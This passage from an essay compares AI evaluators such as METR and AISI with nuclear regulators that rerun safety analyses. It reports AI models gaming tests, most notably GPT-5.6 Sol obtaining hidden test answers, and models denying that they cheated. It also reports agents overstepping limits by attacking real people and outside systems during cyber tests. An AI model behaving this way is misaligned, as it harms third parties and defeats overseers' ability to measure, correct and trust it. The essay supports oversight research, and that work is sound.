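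OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it had also found a real limitation in the test. Similarly, Exelon pointed out a missing step in the NRC's simulations of Exelon's plants. An evaluator can learn from such objections if it publishes enough detail for the developer to repeat the test.

The Astra announcement also contains a safety claim that ARC Prize cannot check with its games. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to test whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This safety claim is much more like a reactor company's accident analysis than a game score is.

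### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR introduced its main measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. This measures difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

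$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are probably too long because the professionals start without the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. A complete evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Much of the work comes after the runs, when METR searches the records for cheating, partly with software, and several people review the suspicious records.

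In June 2026, this review determined the result of METR's pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

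Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times, solving it honestly twice, cheating three times and failing once. Its success rate is 33% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 83% if the tester counts it as success, and 67% if the tester excludes the attempts where it cheated. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in all three ways.

| Attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
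|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the measurement rules out very little. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating had removed every attempt at several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. The third figure is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

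METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, since the model may have been able to solve the task honestly. But if cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do.

A tester could repair the faulty tasks and run them again, or tell the model more firmly not to cheat. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. But a test that prevents cheating measures only what the model can do. The tendency to cheat is a separate safety concern, so the tester has to record it before preventing it.

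METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had to rely partly on the developer's evidence because its own tool no longer gave a usable result.

METR mainly ran a new test, but it also reviewed some material that OpenAI chose to provide. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, written answers to a questionnaire and reports of incidents inside the company. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI already knew from the incidents about some bad behaviour, including attempts to conceal it. METR added the rate of cheating on its own tasks, and found that this rate made a standard measure of the model's ability unusable.

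Two testers have found cheating in several models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In the CheatBench index, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company.

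AI testers have to check how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself, because a model may find a way to get a good result without doing the task. A reactor code can contain a bad formula, but it doesn't search for such shortcuts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. According to Epoch AI, the company started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, while sceptics accused it of exaggerating. AISI had its own way to test the model.

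The institute uses two kinds of cyber test. Short "capture-the-flag" tasks each test a particular skill by having the model break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

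AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range based on an industrial control system. However, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack such equipment.

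In May, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to say much about the improvement from three successes to six. If both versions of Mythos had a 45% chance of finishing, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, since no model had finished it before.

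The amount of computing matters too. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, which a determined attacker could exceed.

AISI ran new tests rather than repeating Anthropic's or auditing its files. The results supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but the simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The May results also showed that another company's model had matched the first version of Mythos on this range within weeks. No developer could easily have established that by testing only its own models.

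Because AISI gives many models the same tasks, it can also estimate a trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is a new, faster trend.

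Running such tests can be dangerous, unlike running a reactor code. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests and resumed most of its work. An overseer that owns such tools therefore needs some of the security it expects from developers.

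### How long the tests last

A reactor code like TRACE can stay in use for decades. AI tests wear out much faster, because the models get better.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A little over three months later, on 8 May, it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

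To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model can do nearly all of METR's tasks, that length is beyond the longest of them, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. This is one reason the treatment of cheating changed Sol's result so much.

Longer tasks would help for a while. If METR could measure reliably up to 64 hours instead of 16, its tests would cover two more doublings. That is 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in its 2025 paper, or about nine months at AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. But one professional would need about eight working days to complete a 64-hour task, and METR prefers to average the times of several people.

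ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, as Willison notes. About six months later, in September, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement. The Standard harness still leaves room above 62.7%, so the same games remain useful under those conditions.

ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. But with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra as generally capable as a person, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It is now working out what its next test should measure.

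AISI built its newest range, Zero Energy, after models began to finish The Last Ones. The new range, built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is harder. It has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no weakness planted by its designers as a way in. Designing, building and securing it took five months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it". According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

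AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range separates Sol from its successors, but the two newer models differ on it only in time and cost. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

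Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. Because the models began partly inside the network, the results don't show whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and test both starting positions.

AISI calls its findings a "conservative estimate", meaning that the models may be capable of more. In nuclear safety, a conservative analysis errs towards pessimism, so readers who know the term from that field could take false comfort from AISI's estimate, which may understate the danger. However, there were no defenders and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which made the attack easier than it would be in practice.

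Comparisons with humans also become less informative as models improve. PhD-level experts scored 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AISI reports that models have since far surpassed the biology score, and a comparison with experts can't show how far beyond them the models have advanced.

A test that has become too easy for the best models can still measure weaker ones. AISI used its older cyber tasks and ranges to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It found that recent open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Last Ones became more useful for tracking open-weight models after Mythos Preview finished it, because AISI can now use it to detect when one of them does the same.

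## Could an AI overseer rerun a developer's safety evidence?

METR, AISI and ARC Prize mostly test AI models on their own tasks. A rerun in the NRC's sense would start from a safety claim the developer has already made and work out the answer again. METR came close to this in autumn 2026, when it examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. This speed-up matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find dangerous behaviour in one model before the next arrives.

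Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. In the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, it estimated that progress had become 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calculated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the figures differ because METR included newer, unreleased models.

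The rerun was only partly independent, because METR had its own analysts but used the company's index and data. The result also depended heavily on METR's choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

An overseer could do such reruns regularly if five premises hold:

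1. It can obtain the inputs.
2. It has a method that can disagree with the developer's.
3. It can validate the method on cases where it knows the answer.
4. The method stays valid for longer than it takes to build.
5. Someone will pay for the staff and computing.

### Obtaining the inputs

The inputs an overseer needs depend on the claim. To check a test score, it needs the model, the test harness, the questions and the run records. To check a claim about the pace of research, it needs data from inside the company. It doesn't have to train the model again, just as the NRC doesn't have to build a reactor.

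The EU AI Act comes closest to putting an overseer in the NRC's position. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. These powers apply from August 2026. The Act permits these evaluations but does not require them, and the same is true of NRC calculations under 50.46.

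The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the largest models, if their revenue is above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework. A developer could pass this audit even if the tests in its framework gave wrong answers.

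Other American laws provide less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits, though California's legislative session for the year had not yet ended. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit developers.

For now, most access is voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can ask it to remove certain material, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. In OpenAI's pilot that summer, METR and Redwood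 Research, another safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each for three weeks. They could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

A developer that grants access voluntarily can withhold the evidence that matters most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Informal contact can be risky too. OpenAI dismissed three employees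 in October, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

These redactions limited what the public could see, but METR had seen the evidence. The NRC also keeps companies' proprietary details from the public and can use them in its own calculations. Private access can also reveal that a public claim is misleading. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had passed that point, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator. The public statement was literally consistent with that figure but left out how close it was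 to two.

Laws can therefore solve the access problem, and the EU has largely done so on paper. But METR lacked the NRC's power to demand an answer. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An NRC reviewer with a similar concern could send the company a formal question and withhold approval until the company resolved it.

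### A method that can disagree

TRACE can predict an accident that has never happened because its conservation equations hold in every reactor, even where its correlations are poor.

No comparable theory predicts what a trained AI model will do. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings, and nobody can work out from these, or from the training data, whether the model will lie to a user when it is under pressure. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's average error from the amount of data and computing used to train it. Like TRACE's correlations, they are fitted to measurements, but they have no equivalent of the conservation equations behind them, and they don't predict most particular behaviours. An overseer therefore mostly has to run the model and record what it does.

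In some ways this is better than a code. The overseer needs no input model, so it can't enter a wrong pipe diameter or an unjustified loss coefficient. It can also repeat a test thousands of times in a few days, whereas the NRC waited years for measurements of an oscillating fuel bundle.

But a test covers only the situations somebody tried. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in a certain situation, the chance that $n$ independent runs all look fine is

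$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. The overseer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If users put the model in that situation a million times a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a reactor can't do. The overseer also can't safely stage a real catastrophe to test the model, whereas the NRC can use TRACE to calculate one.

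Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an AI model is safe depends on who uses it and for what, so nobody can establish its safety by testing the model alone. A TRACE model includes the pumps and valves around the reactor core, and can include the operators' actions. The AI equivalent would be to test the model together with its tools, its monitoring and the people who supervise it.

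Earlier comparisons between nuclear and AI oversight mostly concerned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not the NRC. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI, 2023) proposed something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) was sceptical. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, and AI has no obvious equivalent, but the missing theory is the bigger obstacle to rerunning a developer's safety evidence.

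Without a theory, an overseer and a developer whose test results differ have nothing to show which is right. The NRC's staff are in the same position when two codes disagree, but the difference still helps them find its cause. METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7 differed because they included different models, and an overseer can similarly trace a difference in test scores to the harness, the questions or the grader. An overseer can therefore use its tests to detect disagreements, but not to predict how a model will behave in conditions far from those tested.

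### Testing the test

The NRC checks TRACE against experiments with known results. An AI overseer would similarly need models with known faults, but developers tend to discover serious faults only after their tests have missed them. After Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

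Many existing tests also lack proper controls. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report on tests for scheming, in which researchers look for signs that a model secretly works against its users or developers. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions.

When there are no known faults to test a method on, researchers can create some. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and could not examine its internal settings or training data. A method validated with full access may therefore fail without it.

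A planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one, just as a small test rig may not behave like a full-size reactor. An overseer could also ask for the models involved in the recent incidents and check whether its tests, run in conditions unlike those of the incident, would have given a warning. If they wouldn't have, reassuring results from the same tests on newer models are weak evidence of safety.

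### How long a method lasts

TRACE took about 11 years to build and has been in use for longer than that. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time it was used. If a test takes $b$ months to build and stays useful for $L$ months, an overseer needs at least $b/L$ teams building tests at the same time to always have a usable one. With five months of building and four months of use, two teams are enough, but no number of teams is enough if each test is obsolete by the time it is finished.

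The model can also change during the review. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two unreleased models between August and October, after finishing another in July. Reactor designs can also change during a review, but applicants don't normally replace them with stronger ones every two months.

However, this objection applies mainly to tests of ability. A test of whether a model lies can remain useful much longer, unless models learn to recognise it. An overseer can also keep its software and procedures and replace only the questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes new questions from research papers not yet published. A rerun of a particular result has to remain valid only while somebody relies on that result. This premise is therefore more plausible for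 reruns than for general measures of model capability.

### Who would pay

The public institutes started with small budgets. The British government gave AISI's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in fiscal year 2024. Neither figure is a good guide to what the institutes spend now.

METR's funding has grown quickly, and in August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from AISI and from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of their computing for free.

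Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. The two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor known for asking difficult questions may get little work.

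The NRC's fees are a better arrangement. An applicant pays for the staff's hours, but the agency chooses the staff and decides what they check. An AI overseer could charge developers the same way if a law gave it the power.

Money may not be the main constraint. If one researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, $71 million would buy about 140 person-years. Finding that many qualified people outside the AI companies would be harder than funding them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with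 the company's documents, which would leave little time for reruns.

### Safety research done by AI

Developers increasingly use AI systems for safety research, and these systems could soon produce more evidence than people can read. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests.

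For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open-weight model with it, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then read the others' results and tried again. The score is based on how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

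If a model's honesty score rises from 0.40 to 0.91, for example, the method has closed 85% of the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if just one test showed no improvement.

The best methods also worked on a test that the automated researchers never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly did well in Petri, a tool that simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the automated researchers, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

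An overseer could rerun most of this, since the code, tests and small models are public. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the Petri score of an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That result matters more for the safety of real products, but anyone outside Anthropic would need the early version to rerun the experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that has no such score. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent based on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their datasets were too small or artificial to support their conclusions. When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added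 caveats instead of starting again. Another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems on one of the questions.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Even so, the failures suggest that rerunning the agents' code would have been the wrong check. It would probably have produced the same numbers, because the fault was in what the agents concluded from them.

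Reading the work takes a lot of time. The researchers spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology, where some of them describe the study. AI reviewers might reduce that time. They never recommended accepting either paper and identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are most worried about research that looks convincing but contains undetected errors. They expect such errors in tasks without a clear measure of success, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reruns are therefore most useful for results like Chen and colleagues', where a number can be right or wrong. They are least useful for open-ended research, which Bowkis and colleagues consider the most dangerous to automate.

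### An illustration: rerunning the deception result

The following example shows how an overseer could rerun a test to check the 85% figure for deception, which Chen and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. No overseer is known to have done this rerun.

The overseer retrains Gemma with the winning method, the next four on the leaderboard and 15 others chosen at random, each with five new random starting points. At half an hour each, the 100 runs take 50 hours on one graphics processor. The repeats matter because the winner's score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear about five points better than the average. The 15 random methods help show whether methods ranked higher on the leaderboard also do better when retrained.

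The overseer also reads some of the research records. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, mostly resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score. If the overseer reads 150 of the other 1,562 records and finds no cheating, about 2% of the 1,562, or roughly 30 records, could still contain some.

**Which models to test on.** The overseer prepares copies of Gemma with known faults and gives them to its testers without labels.

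| Copy of Gemma | What the overseer trained it to do | What a good test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing new | The original rate of lying |
| Frequent liar | Lie whenever the user applies pressure | A high rate |
| Selective liar | Lie only about its own earlier mistakes | Lies on that subject and few elsewhere |
| Benchmark-trained liar | Answer honestly only when a question looks like a public test | A good score on public tests and a bad one on new questions |
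| Evader | Refuse to answer under pressure | Few lies, but few useful answers |

If the testers can't tell these copies apart, the overseer stops and improves the test. If they can, it applies Anthropic's winning method to the copies that lie. A method that makes models more honest should reduce the selective lies too, but one that mainly improves test scores might not.

A model deceives when it states something it "knows" to be false, so the tester first asks a question neutrally to find out what the model "knows", then asks it again under pressure. A simple rule can compare short answers. For longer ones, two people grade a random sample of 300, and a model from a different developer grades them all. The overseer reports how often the grading model agrees with the people, and also runs the original grader on the same answers.

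Suppose the winning method closes 78% of the gap with the original tests and grader. The loss of seven points is probably due to luck in the original selection. With new questions and the overseer's grader, the method closes only 55%. If the original grader gives 75% on the same answers, most of the remaining difference comes from the graders, and the 300 answers graded by people should show which grader is wrong. The overseer then sends Anthropic the disputed answers and asks for an explanation, as the NRC would.

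The overseer could also repeat the entire search with another company's model as the researcher, which would show whether the result depends on Claude. Chen and colleagues estimate that each automated researcher costs $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the graphics processors. The people who design the tests and grade the answers would still cost far more.

### When the overseer's tools run on the developer's models

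In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude proposed the methods, approved the code and decided which suspicious records showed cheating. An overseer that used Claude to recheck this work would be like NRC staff checking a company's calculation with the company's own code.

Two graders that each miss 20% of lies will both miss the same lie only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but this may rise to nearly 20% if they are copies of the same model. Graders from different companies fall in between, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

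Independent evaluators already depend on developers in this way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free access to Anthropic's models during its assessment of the company, mostly to analyse data. METR had human analysts and may have checked the results carefully, but a mistake Claude tends to make in such work would affect both Anthropic's analysis and METR's. A company that hosts the overseer's model can also change or withdraw it, and may be able to see the overseer's questions.

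An overseer could protect itself from interference by running an open-weight model on its own computers. AISI estimates that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. They may still be good enough for grading, because recognising a lie when the correct answer is at hand is often easier than doing the original task. They are less likely to be good enough to find a subtle flaw in a stronger model's research.

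The developer's model can still be useful. Because they asked a different question, Shanlai Lu and colleagues found a dangerous case that NuScale had left out, even though they used the company's own code. An overseer could likewise ask Claude to look for faults in Anthropic's research, as long as the overseer isn't reassured if Claude finds none.

The overseer can also measure how much the shared origin matters by giving Claude 100 known lies from a Claude model and 100 equally difficult ones from another company's model. If Claude misses 20 of the first set and only five of the second, the overseer should use a different grader for Anthropic's models.
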